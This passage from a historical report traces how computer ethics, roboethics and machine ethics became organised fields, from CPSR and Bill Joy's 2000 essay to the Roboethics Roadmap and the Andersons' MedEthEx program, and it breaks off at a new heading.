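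Powell shows that other researchers saw the dangers, but not that they agreed with Weizenbaum that scientists should refuse some kinds of work. Few leading AI researchers shared that view. The men at the Villa Serbelloni recommended more research, including programs that could understand other programs, and put off the rest. Weizenbaum's book also did not offer a plan that others could easily take up. Sarasin (2022), rereading it more than forty years later, found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

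### Computing professionals against the arms race

The first lasting organisation in this area grew out of fear of nuclear war. In October 1981, computer researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, began discussing the danger by email. Severo Ornstein and Laura Gould led the group that became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which incorporated in 1983. *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* also calls Weizenbaum a co-founder.

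CPSR campaigned mainly against two American programmes. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles, in March 1983. Later that year the Defense Department's research agency published its plan for Strategic Computing, which would pay for self-driving military vehicles, an automatic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage naval battles. CPSR members argued that such software might behave unpredictably in situations its designers had not foreseen, and that these situations would be common in war.

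In 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from a panel advising the missile defence programme. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear attack. That October Parnas and Weizenbaum spoke against the system in a public debate at MIT that CPSR helped to organise.

Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, made the campaign's most general argument. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification depends on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. In October 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack when the moon rose over Norway. The equipment worked as designed, but its designers had not allowed for the moon. Wiener had made a similar complaint about war games with artificial rules.

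CPSR had most of the features of a movement, including a clear aim, dues-paying members, annual meetings and press attention. But it campaigned against governments trusting machines with jobs they couldn't do, rather than to prepare for the machines Good had warned about, which would be too intelligent to control. Wiener had both concerns, but campaigners trying to persuade Congress that military AI would not work had little reason to discuss machines more intelligent than people.

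After the Cold War, CPSR turned mainly to civil liberties. In 1994 it collected tens of thousands of signatures against the Clipper chip, an encryption device that would have let the American government decode private telephone calls.

### Computer ethics after 1985

Philosophers, meanwhile, were building an academic field. James Moor's 1985 article "What is Computer Ethics?" gave it a subject of its own. Moor called computers "logically malleable", meaning that people can make them do almost anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. Computers therefore keep creating new choices that no rules cover, and Moor called each gap a "policy vacuum". People may have to clear up a confusion before they can fill the gap. To decide who owns a program, for example, they have to decide whether a program is more like an idea or a product.

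Moor also pointed out that most of what a computer does is invisible, so a programmer's preferences can affect the result without anyone noticing. His example was an airline reservation system that tended to suggest the flights of the company that ran it. Ascher's summaries of computer stories included no such bias, but by 1985 there was a real case.

Moor's definition could cover intelligent machines, since nobody had a policy for them, but in practice it directed attention to powers that people already had, because a policy vacuum appears when somebody can do something new. Moor had looked further ahead in a 1979 article, "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?", which took up Weizenbaum's question. He answered that evidence should determine whether a computer was competent at a task, but that people should never let computers decide basic human goals and values. The 1979 article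 attracted far fewer followers than his 1985 article.

The spread of the internet in the 1990s gave the field much more to do. Capurro, who recalls the change in *The Age of Artificial Intelligences* (2020), belonged in the early 1990s to a group that the Association of German Engineers had set up to study the social and ethical problems of AI. Its 1992 report warned against misleading analogies between human thought and programs that manipulate symbols. A few years later, the internet dominated the discussion. Capurro founded the International Center for Information Ethics in 1999 with about 20 members, and the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* began the same year. Organised ethics was growing quickly just before 2000, but in computer ethics the growth centred on privacy, access and free speech online.

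### Explanations for the delay

One explanation is that AI's failed predictions, and the loss of money that followed, delayed organised work. The best evidence for this concerns Michie. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report to the British government that criticised AI research, Michie's in particular, and recommended moving money to more practical work. Powell found that Michie's plans for the Villa Serbelloni meeting changed as the threat to funding grew. In April 1971 Michie had proposed to discuss only dangers, under the title "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By the time of the meeting, the title referred to "social implications", and the group listed benefits as well as risks. Powell suggests that Lighthill's report may have influenced Michie, but the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

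The explanation fits McCarthy less well. He worked in the United States and had his own reason for waiting, since he expected AI to help solve the problems it created. Michie also kept trying to revive the discussion for several years after the money was lost.

The Strategic Computing programme and a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules, brought money back to AI in the mid-1980s. If a shortage of money had been the main obstacle, a field concerned with the ethics of intelligent machines should have appeared then. Instead, CPSR campaigned against military software. Failed predictions probably mattered more than budgets, because they made the whole subject seem distant, and AI's poor reputation outlasted the shortage of money.

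The explanation that people were occupied with more immediate problems is more convincing for CPSR and computer ethics. People who might have worked on intelligent machines worked instead on problems such as missile software in 1985, encryption in 1994 and the internet in 1999. This shows that some computer scientists and philosophers were willing to organise around an ethical problem and chose ones they could already see, though it does not show that they would otherwise have chosen AI.

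The association with fiction is harder to test, because people seldom record the subjects they decided not to take seriously. Good and Wiener both linked the subject with science fiction in the 1960s. The clearest testimony comes from Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he had always felt conscious robots belonged "in the realm of science fiction". He had read Asimov and watched *Star Trek* as a teenager, and later wondered why stories of murderous robots had not worried him.

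Another reason Joy gave was that, in decades of designing software and microprocessors, he had never felt he was building anything intelligent, because the software was so fragile and so obviously unable to think. His experience with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, suggests that this reason was the more important one. In 1989 he told a conference that scientists could not ignore its ethical problems. Then physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or not soon, and he went back to writing software for the internet. He returned to the subject in 1999 after a physicist told him that electronics at that scale had become practical. His concern rose and fell with how near he thought the technology was, so by "science fiction" he may have mostly meant things he did not expect to see.

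### Joy's argument

Joy's essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, a magazine known for its enthusiasm about technology. He had met Ray Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil told him that people would soon become robots or merge with them, and gave him part of a forthcoming book. Joy respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor, and took the idea seriously for the first time.

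The passage in the book that most disturbed Joy was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and injured a friend of Joy's. It described how people might drift into dependence on machines, handing over one decision after another because the machines gave better results, until society became too complex for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Butler and Wiener had said much the same. Joy, who learned who wrote the passage only after reading it, thought Kaczynski criminally insane but found some merit in the reasoning.

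He found a second route to disaster in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the continent to North America, slightly more efficient mammals from the north displaced nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, even if no robot attacked anyone.

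Joy's own contribution was to connect robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, arguing that all three could produce things that copy themselves. If a robot builds one copy of itself each month and every copy does the same, there are 4,096 robots after a year and more than 16 million after two. A single accident could therefore grow beyond anyone's control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large facilities, but Joy expected these technologies to require mainly knowledge, so that even small groups could cause mass destruction.

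Joy estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every 18 months. He thought this would be enough to make intelligent robots possible. This inference is the weakest step in the essay, because a faster computer still needs a program, and Joy admitted that after 20 years of trying he had not made ordinary software as reliable as he wanted.

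Joy also thought that defences would fail. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators, as an immune system destroys germs. But an immune system can attack the body it protects, and Joy saw nothing to stop the shield from attacking living things. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the knowledge behind them.

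His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. He wanted inspections on a much larger scale and a code of conduct for scientists like the Hippocratic oath. The precedent is less reassuring than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, as Russia's president admitted in 1992. The treaty had no inspections that might have caught it. Giving up commercial robotics would have been even harder, since companies had far more to lose.

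### The replies

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that relinquishment was hopeless, that the new technologies were inevitable, and that society needed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight for them. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an angrier reply on the website of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group, accused Joy of being ignorant of earlier thinking about future technologies. The complaint shows that some people outside the universities already considered the subject theirs.

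John Seely Brown of Xerox and the historian Paul Duguid made a more fundamental objection. Joy had written that society was moving into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) replied that he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology. Courts, governments, consumers, professional bodies and protesters also affect what happens to an invention. In 1974 nuclear experts predicted about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100, partly because of public opposition and regulation.

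Genetically modified food was a more recent example. Within a few years, European regulators, Indian farmers and American activists had left a seemingly unstoppable industry struggling. StarLink, a modified maize, had earned its maker less than $1 million in licences but was costing it hundreds of millions after traces were found where they should not have been.

Brown and Duguid answered the argument from self-replication with the example of Thomas Malthus, an economist who expected population to double every 25 years while food production grew by a fixed amount each time. After 200 years, or eight doublings, population would be 256 times as large and food production only nine times. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. The formula for Joy's robots holds only while every new robot can find parts and energy, and people can restrict both. The first artificial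 replicators would also be fragile and work only under controlled conditions.

They were especially doubtful about robots. At an MIT conference on humanoid robots in September 2000, experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. Experts who build robots have an obvious interest in that answer, but it shows how far Joy's fears were from ordinary opinion in robotics.

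The reply is strong against Joy's claim that nobody was restraining the new technologies. It is less fair about his remedy, which Brown and Duguid treat mainly as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work, although Joy had also proposed social institutions such as treaties and inspections. Their examples are also limited. Protesters and regulators could oppose modified crops because the crops spread slowly enough for people to react, but Joy was worried about an accident that would leave no time. For that case, Brown and Duguid relied on laboratories watching one another and sharing countermeasures, which might work for a known organism but fail for an unexpected one.

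Both sides wanted more organisation. Joy had raised his concerns at the Aspen Institute and asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take them up with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. Brown and Duguid called for radically new institutions and thought a prophet of doom could be useful if his warning led people to prevent what he predicted.

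### Robots on sale and older precedents

Joy mentioned "our first pet robots" as a sign of how quickly technology was advancing. Sony had put AIBO, a robot dog, on sale in 1999, and sold its first 3,000 in Japan within about 20 minutes. Honda had shown a walking humanoid robot in 1996 and presented a smaller one, ASIMO, in 2000. The Roomba vacuum cleaner followed in 2002. These machines brought robots out of factories, where trained workers kept their distance, and into homes with children and old people. Although none of them threatened anyone's survival, questions about safety, attachment and responsibility became practical ones for the engineers who built them.

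Nuclear physics and genetics offered models of what worried scientists could do. Joy described how physicists built the atomic bomb to stop Hitler and carried on after Germany's defeat, and he thought the Pugwash conferences had begun about 15 years too late. Geneticists acted earlier in their field's development. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met the following year at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health then issued guidelines. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, later followed their example and issued its own.

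These precedents help to explain the form that organised work took, but not its date, because they were already familiar in the 1970s. In 1976 McCarthy asked Weizenbaum to say where he stood on recombinant DNA, and Weizenbaum often invoked the atomic scientists. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, and the arguments over genetically modified food fit the date better. New money was also available, as the American nanotechnology programme that started in 2000 funded studies of ethical and social effects, which the Human Genome Project had also done since 1990.

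### Causes that people named and causes that historians infer

Capurro and Joy both explained why they acted when they did. Capurro described his centre as a response to the worldwide challenge of digital networks. Joy cited his conversation with Kurzweil, the news about molecular electronics and the prospect of 30 more years of faster computers. The events they cited happened shortly before they acted, which supports their explanations, although people can be wrong about their own motives and Joy was writing to persuade. Veruggio later drew on Joy's essay when he argued for roboethics.

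The influence of funding on Michie is a historian's inference from letters and changes of plan. The idea that more immediate problems drew people's attention is inferred from what they did instead. The evidence for the influence of Asilomar or Pugwash is largely resemblance, except where somebody cited them. Cheap communication may also have mattered, since CPSR began with electronic mail and Joy's critics answered him online within weeks, but none of the people discussed here gave it as a reason.

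Organised work began around 2000 because several causes, which motivated different people, happened to arise within a few years of one another. The evidence does not support a single cause for all of it, and AI had made no breakthrough that would account for it. Markoff (2000), reporting on Joy's essay when it came out, called Joy "an unlikely prophet" because he was breaking with an optimistic industry. Joy's alarm came mainly from forecasts about hardware. The internet explains Capurro's centre but not a fear of human extinction, and a robot dog might worry an engineer who had no interest in superhuman intelligence.

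## How did robot ethics and machine ethics become organised fields?

Engineers building robots to work among people were the first to organise. Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, worked with José María Galván, a professor of theology in Rome, on what they called "technoethics", the ethical dimension of technology. Galván spoke about it in 2001 at a workshop on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. According to Veruggio, Dario contrasted engineers who had built industrial robots for technical specialists with those who now had to design robots that could cooperate with people.

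Galván spoke again in 2002, at a workshop that opened the main international conference on robotics and automation. In December 2003 the IEEE's robotics magazine published his paper, so it reached engineers who would not have read a theology journal.

### From Sanremo to Barcelona

Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, partly to remind people of bioethics, which was already well established. His Scuola di Robotica in Genoa organised the Sanremo symposium of January 2004 with Dario's laboratory and a theological institute in Rome. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists joined the roboticists for two days of debate. The sessions covered robots that help people, the problems of living with them, and "Robots beyond Humans".

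One of the anthropologists, Daniela Cerqui, sorted the participants by their attitude to ethics. Some regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no moral or social responsibility in it. Others asked whether particular uses of robots were good or bad, and wanted robots to respect social conventions, for instance when helping elderly people. Cerqui thought these questions important, but pointed out that the participants were judging good and bad by the current values of industrialised countries. A third group asked long-term questions, such as whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones.

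Veruggio gives no numbers for these groups, so we can't tell how many people at the symposium believed that ethics was not their business. "Long-term" had an unusual meaning at Sanremo. Cerqui's examples were the gaps in access to technology between North and South and between young and old, and they did not include I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine.

A few weeks later, on 25 February 2004, participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. They expected the next generation of robots to coexist with people as partners, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. These hopes placed no duty on anyone who makes or sells robots. The signatories also wanted public organisations to introduce robots to encourage their adoption, so the declaration was partly a way of promoting the industry.

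In 2003 the Japanese government set up a special zone in and around Fukuoka where companies could test robots among people under looser rules. According to a timeline of roboethics kept by the Barcelona robotics institute IRI, officials found it hard to regulate complex interactions between robots and people in advance and preferred to see what happened.

The IEEE's technical committee on roboethics also dates from 2004. Its members were Dario, Ron Arkin from the United States and Kazuo Tanie from Japan. They planned to use meetings and publications to study unintended military uses of robotics research, the protection of human integrity in dealings with robotic and bionic systems, and the idea of robot ethics. They had no power to make rules for other engineers.

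On 18 April 2005 the committee held a workshop in Barcelona during that year's robotics and automation conference. Arkin spoke on robots in warfare, and Dario on systems that join living tissue to machines. Takanori Shibata, who had designed a robot seal to comfort patients, spoke on "artificial emotional creatures". Atsuo Takanishi of Waseda compared attitudes to robots in Japan and Europe, and Galván returned to technoethics. The engineers knew from their own work what the machines could do, but they also had an interest in being allowed to continue that work.

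Veruggio argued in his talk that roboticists should discuss ethics early. Nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethical consequences of their research only when "dramatic and troubling events" forced them to. By then many people were so shocked that they wanted to stop the applications or control them strictly. He said that robotics was becoming just as important, and that people were already asking whether robots could be dangerous. He cited Bill Joy's essay and the nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat, a former head of the Pugwash conferences, who had warned about intelligent robots that could copy themselves.

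The history of nuclear physics supports this argument better than the history of genetics. The biologists at Asilomar discussed the risks before any disaster, yet many Europeans turned against genetically modified food in the 1990s. Veruggio hoped that early discussion would make research safer and also lead the public to trust researchers. It may make research safer, but it does not guarantee that trust.

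### The Genoa Roadmap

EURON, the European robotics network, agreed in 2005 to fund a working meeting on roboethics. Veruggio announced it for Rome that October, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The organisers chose people who had taken part in earlier meetings on the subject, were interested in applied ethics and could work across cultures. Cerqui's first group, the engineers who saw no ethical side to their work, were therefore unlikely to be invited.

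More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the Roboethics Roadmap that came out of the meeting. EURON presents the 42-page July 2006 version as a preliminary, incomplete classification of sensitive problems that have no easy answers. It also says that the contributors had no authority to issue a declaration of principles.

The Roadmap sorts robots by the problems they raise for society more than by their technology. Its eight groups are:

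- humanoids
- industrial production systems
- household servants and intelligent homes
- robots connected through networks
- outdoor robots on land, at sea, in the air and in space
- robots in health care
- military robots
- robots for education and entertainment

The Roadmap puts surgical robots and robotic aids for disabled people under health care, for example, though they have little machinery in common. For each group of robots, it lists benefits, problems and recommendations.

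Veruggio had already described in Barcelona some problems that could arise without any robot malfunctioning. Companies might hold so many patents on intelligent machines that most people could not afford them. Households might come to depend on robot servants more than on television or the internet. A country that could fight with robots would have less to lose in a war, because fewer of its own people would die.

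The contributors borrowed much of their ethics from other fields. Headings such as "Non-Discrimination and Non-Stigmatization" and "Sharing of Benefits" closely follow UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics, and the questions about privacy, accuracy, property and access come from computer ethics. This borrowing quickly gave the new subject some respectable principles, but very few of them are specific to robots.

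The Roadmap covers only the following ten years. The contributors thought they could reasonably infer some developments in that period from the robotics of the day. They could not infer the development of robots with consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity, so they considered it premature to ask whether people should avoid treating robots as slaves, or owed them the respect and rights that human workers have.

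The contributors also left out the robot's own moral decisions, although they knew other researchers were working on them. They wanted to deal first with the people who design, make and use robots, because some of the problems those people could cause were urgent. An army might use robots against a population that had none, terrorists might get hold of them, and surgeons might implant robotic parts to enhance healthy people. The contributors added that there would be no basis for putting ethics into a robot's control system until roboethics was established in society.

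That last claim is too strong for research. A small team can write and test a moral rule for a machine without waiting for society, and one had done so by 2006. The claim is more reasonable for selling robots, since somebody has to decide whether the moral rule is acceptable and who is responsible for any mistakes it causes.

The Roadmap's introduction also fits badly with its ten-year limit. To show that the subject is important, it predicts that in the twenty-first century humanity will live with "the first alien intelligence", meaning robots. By adopting the limit, the contributors made their work manageable but ruled out most of the questions that an alien intelligence would raise.

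EURON also claimed that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet faced any practical ethical cases or dramatic situations, although an industrial robot had killed a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. The contributors may have seen such deaths as a factory safety issue and counted only events that turn the public against a whole technology as ethical cases.

Veruggio presented the Roadmap at a workshop during a robotics conference in Rome in April 2007, and another workshop followed in Kobe in 2009. At the Rome conference, a South Korean ministry announced a Robot Ethics Charter, but ten years later IRI could find no trace of a finished charter. The European Union also funded Ethicbots, a project on the ethics of joining human beings to robotic, bionic and software systems, from late 2005 to April 2008.

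### Machine ethics before 2005

The term "machine ethics" existed for years before the field held any meetings. Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics* traces it to Mitchell Waldrop's 1987 article "A Question of Responsibility". Waldrop argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to. He concluded that people should think explicitly about what those values were, and suggested a "theory and practice of machine ethics".

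In "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked how to build a machine that behaves morally when philosophers disagree about what morality requires. They also noted that a machine that behaved like a person might not be good enough, because people often behave badly, but that the calculations needed for perfect behaviour might be beyond any computer.

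The three philosophers considered a version of Turing's test that avoids defining morality. An evaluator reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did in the same situation and says which acted less morally. The machine passes if the evaluator does not pick it significantly more often than the person. Allen and his colleagues recognised that this sets a low standard, since a machine could pass by being no worse than ordinary people. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, preferred to compare the machine with a trained ethicist and to examine the reasons each gave.

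Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, did most to turn machine ethics into a field. With the computer scientist Chris Armen, they presented "Towards Machine Ethics" in 2004 at a workshop of AAAI, the American association for AI research. In autumn 2005 they organised the AAAI symposium on machine ethics. According to *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007), the symposium brought computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was and to compare ways of building an ethical machine. In 2006 the Andersons edited a special issue of the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on the subject.

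The Andersons argued that machines acting on their own could hurt people, and that programming a moral theory might expose faults philosophers had missed. They also feared that the public would refuse to allow autonomous machines unless researchers could build in safeguards, and Veruggio had a similar worry about public opinion. The Andersons offered machine ethics as a more realistic response to Joy's concerns than giving up the technology.

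Researchers tried very different methods. At the 2005 symposium, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that a household robot should search the web for how people usually judge an action and follow the majority. They argued that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, so imitating millions of them might be safer than obeying a few experts. But people write about unusual behaviour more often than about ordinary behaviour, and users may expect a robot to behave better than the average person.

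Marcello Guarini trained a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) on cases of killing and letting die. It gave plausible answers to new cases but could not give reasons for them, and Guarini concluded that a machine also needs principles to correct what it learned early on. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello wanted robot makers to be able to prove in formal logic that a robot would take only permitted actions. Such a proof would show that the robot obeyed its rules, but people would still have to choose good rules.

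### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

These researchers also needed to agree on what they were trying to build. James Moor, the philosopher who had helped to define computer ethics, offered an answer in the 2006 special issue. He restated it for other philosophers the next year (Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*). He distinguished these kinds of agent:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm. Moor's examples include a watch that helps its owner to be on time, and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the demand for enslaved boys.
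- An implicit ethical agent has ethical precautions built into its design. A cash machine gives out the right amount of money, and an aircraft's warning system tells the pilots when they are too close to the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and settle conflicts between principles.
- A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements in many cases, and has consciousness, intentions and free will. A normal adult human being is the standard example.

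The hospital robot described at the start of this report has an ethical impact by delivering medicines. If its drawer opens only for the patient named on the prescription, it is also an implicit ethical agent. To be an explicit ethical agent, it would need principles for deciding what to do when a patient refuses a dose.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, because implicit ones were already common and full ones might never exist. He thought an explicit agent could work without consciousness, as a chess program does, if it received the right information and processed it well. He also thought it would not need free will, which people need to resist temptation, because engineers could build a robot that is not tempted.

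Moor thought the most serious obstacle was computers' lack of common sense, which ethical decisions often require. He expected robots to do better in narrow tasks, and suggested that a robot might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 more fairly and efficiently than officials did.

Moor admitted that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objected more fundamentally that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. This is persuasive for the watch, which does nothing that anyone would normally call acting. The objection matters less for engineers, who can use Moor's list to describe how much moral reasoning a machine contains, whatever they call it.

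### How MedEthEx learned from four patients

Anderson, Anderson and Armen built MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers and is one of the clearest early examples of machine ethics. They describe it in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), a paper in the special issue.

They had started with a simpler program, Jeremy, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Jeremy recommends whichever action will probably produce the most pleasure overall. For each person affected by an action, the user rates the pleasure or displeasure from 2 to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone affected, and compares the total with those of the alternatives. For example, an action that is very likely to please one person greatly and somewhat likely to displease two others slightly has a total of 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 =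 0.6.

A computer can calculate totals easily and without favouring friends. But the researchers rejected the theory behind Jeremy because it could recommend killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross left people to resolve conflicts between duties by intuition, but the researchers wanted a program to find a rule from cases on which ethicists already agreed.

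They chose a single kind of dilemma, in which a health worker recommends a treatment and a competent adult patient refuses it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Each option gets a separate score for each of three duties. The scores for preventing harm and for improving the patient's quality of life run from −2 to +2. For respecting the patient's autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of influences such as pain or irrational fear. Otherwise it scores +1.

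The researchers trained the program on four cases. The scores below are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| Patient | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Refuses a drug that would only ease symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
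| Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Refuses safe surgery for a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

MedEthEx also received each case in reverse, as an example of the wrong choice. It started with a rule that allowed either option to be better than the other, then added conditions until the rule fitted all eight examples.

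The rule works on differences between the scores. Let H, B and A be the advantage of one option over the other in harm, benefit and autonomy. MedEthEx prefers that option if at least one of these statements is true:

- A is at least 3.
- H is at least −1, B is at least −3 and A is at least −1.
- H is at least 1 and A is at least −2.
- B is at least 3 and A is at least −2.

For the man who denies that he has cancer, trying again has H = 1 − (−1) = 2, B = 2 and A = −1 − 1 = −2. The third statement is true, so the program recommends trying again. For the religious patient, trying again has H = 4 and B = 4, but A = −3, which is too low for any of the statements to be true. Accepting has A = 3, so the program recommends accepting, even though he will probably die.

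Under this principle, health workers should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit. The researchers believed that nobody had stated the principle before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgements.

A simple set of weights, like those in Arthur Samuel's checkers program, could not have produced this rule. If h, b and a are the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy, the cancer patient's case requires 2h + 2b to be greater than 2a, so h + b must be greater than a. The religious patient's case requires 3a to be greater than 4h + 4b, so h + b must be less than three-quarters of a. No positive weights can satisfy both conditions. The problem depends partly on the scale, because suitable weights would exist if a fully autonomous decision had scored +10 instead of +2.

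### How much did the program discover?

This dilemma has 18 possible cases, because there are two levels of autonomy, three of possible harm and three of possible benefit. The researchers trained MedEthEx on four of them, and its rule gave the answers they considered correct in the other 14.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 14 cases follow from the four examples by common sense. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the doctor should also accept one with less at stake. That settles eight cases, and similar reasoning settles four more. The program had to go beyond such reasoning in only two cases, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and treatment would prevent harm without otherwise improving the patient's life. In both, MedEthEx recommended trying again to change the patient's mind, and the researchers agreed.

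The people who enter the scores also make many of the moral judgements. The first patient refuses because of his religion, and the fourth because he is resigned to being an outcast. The researchers counted the religious refusal as fully autonomous and the other as less than fully autonomous. Many people would agree, but some would ask why a belief the patient has probably held since childhood is freer than one that came from years of rejection. MedEthEx cannot address this question because its input is only a +2 or a +1. Its interface provides questions to help users choose the scores, but those also come from ethicists.

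The researchers also took the right answers from ethicists, using a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the judgment of their own team's ethicist, whose views they thought reflected a general consensus. No later event shows that a doctor was morally right to accept a refusal, whereas a program that looks for cancer in scans can learn from what later happened to the patients and so correct the doctors who first read the scans. If the ethicists share a mistake, the ethics program will learn it, and testing the program against their opinions will not reveal it.

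In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson asked what would follow if ethicists disagreed. They replied that most ethicists reject the view that moral questions have no single correct answers. They argued that people dwell on unsettled disputes such as abortion and forget how much agreement exists, for instance that slavery is wrong. They had started with medical ethics because it has more consensus than other areas.

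The example of slavery also supports the critics. As the Andersons noted, people did not always agree that slavery was wrong, and a program trained on respectable opinion in an earlier century might have learned to defend it. The Andersons wanted any such theory to allow for updates as disputes are settled. Updates would help once opinion had changed, but the program could not be used to show that opinion needed to change.

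Their second reply was that describing a dilemma exactly might settle it, or at least show where ethicists disagree. MedEthEx supports this to some extent, because anyone who disputes its advice on the religious patient has to say whether the autonomy score or the rule is wrong. This makes the disagreement clearer than it is in most arguments about such cases.

Finally, the Andersons proposed that machines should act only where ethicists agree, even if this rules out some uses people would like. This sensible limit is the most useful of their replies, but it does not solve the problem with the scores. Ethicists may agree that a doctor should respect a fully autonomous refusal and still disagree about whether a particular patient's refusal is fully autonomous.

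The researchers also limited the risk by making MedEthEx an adviser, so a person supplies the facts and decides whether to follow its recommendation. They expected the public to accept an adviser more easily than a machine that acted on its own.

Their next program, EthEl, was more independent. It reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and uses the rule from MedEthEx to decide what to do when they ignore the reminder. A doctor enters when each dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, how much good taking it would do, and how many hours would pass before the full effect. EthEl raises the scores for harm and lost benefit as time passes. When they are high enough to outweigh the patient's autonomy, it notifies the doctor or another supervisor.

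The Andersons claimed in 2007 that EthEl met Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, at least minimally. Earlier that year, Moor had called explicit ethical robots "futuristic at the moment". The two views differ mostly in how strictly they read his definition. EthEl applies an ethical principle to choose its actions, but Moor wanted an agent that could identify what matters ethically in a variety of situations. EthEl handles only one situation and relies on a doctor to tell it what is at stake.

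### Two fields with little in common

Roboethics and machine ethics developed in the same few years, but with different participants and funders. Roboethics began among European and Japanese engineers, with theologians and lawyers at their meetings, and the European Union paid for much of the work. Roboethicists produced a long list of questions about eight kinds of robot. Machine ethics began with American philosophers and computer scientists at AAAI meetings. The US National Science Foundation helped to pay for the Andersons' research, which produced a working answer to one question about one kind of patient.

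A hospital that bought a robot in 2006 could have used the Roadmap to list its concerns, but would have found no procedure for settling them. MedEthEx offered a procedure, but did not address who would be responsible for a bad recommendation or whether the hospital should buy the robot at all.

The two groups knew of each other. EURON's contributors had read papers on machines as moral agents and had chosen to postpone that subject. Arkin belonged to the IEEE's roboethics committee, and by 2007 he was also working on machine ethics, designing software to stop armed robots from breaking the laws of war. In July of that year, CEPE, a computer ethics conference series that began in the 1990s, covered both subjects at its meeting in San Diego. Its organisers had made roboethics a topic, and the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia presented a paper on using logic to model machine ethics.

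## How did the first institutes concerned with advanced AI begin?

The Roboethics Roadmap covered the next ten years and postponed questions about machines with minds of their own. The founders of the first institutes for advanced AI thought that machines more intelligent than people might arrive within a few decades, and that the goals of those machines would then decide humanity's future. Few of the founders worked in robotics, and several knew each other from an email list.

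### Vinge and the Extropians

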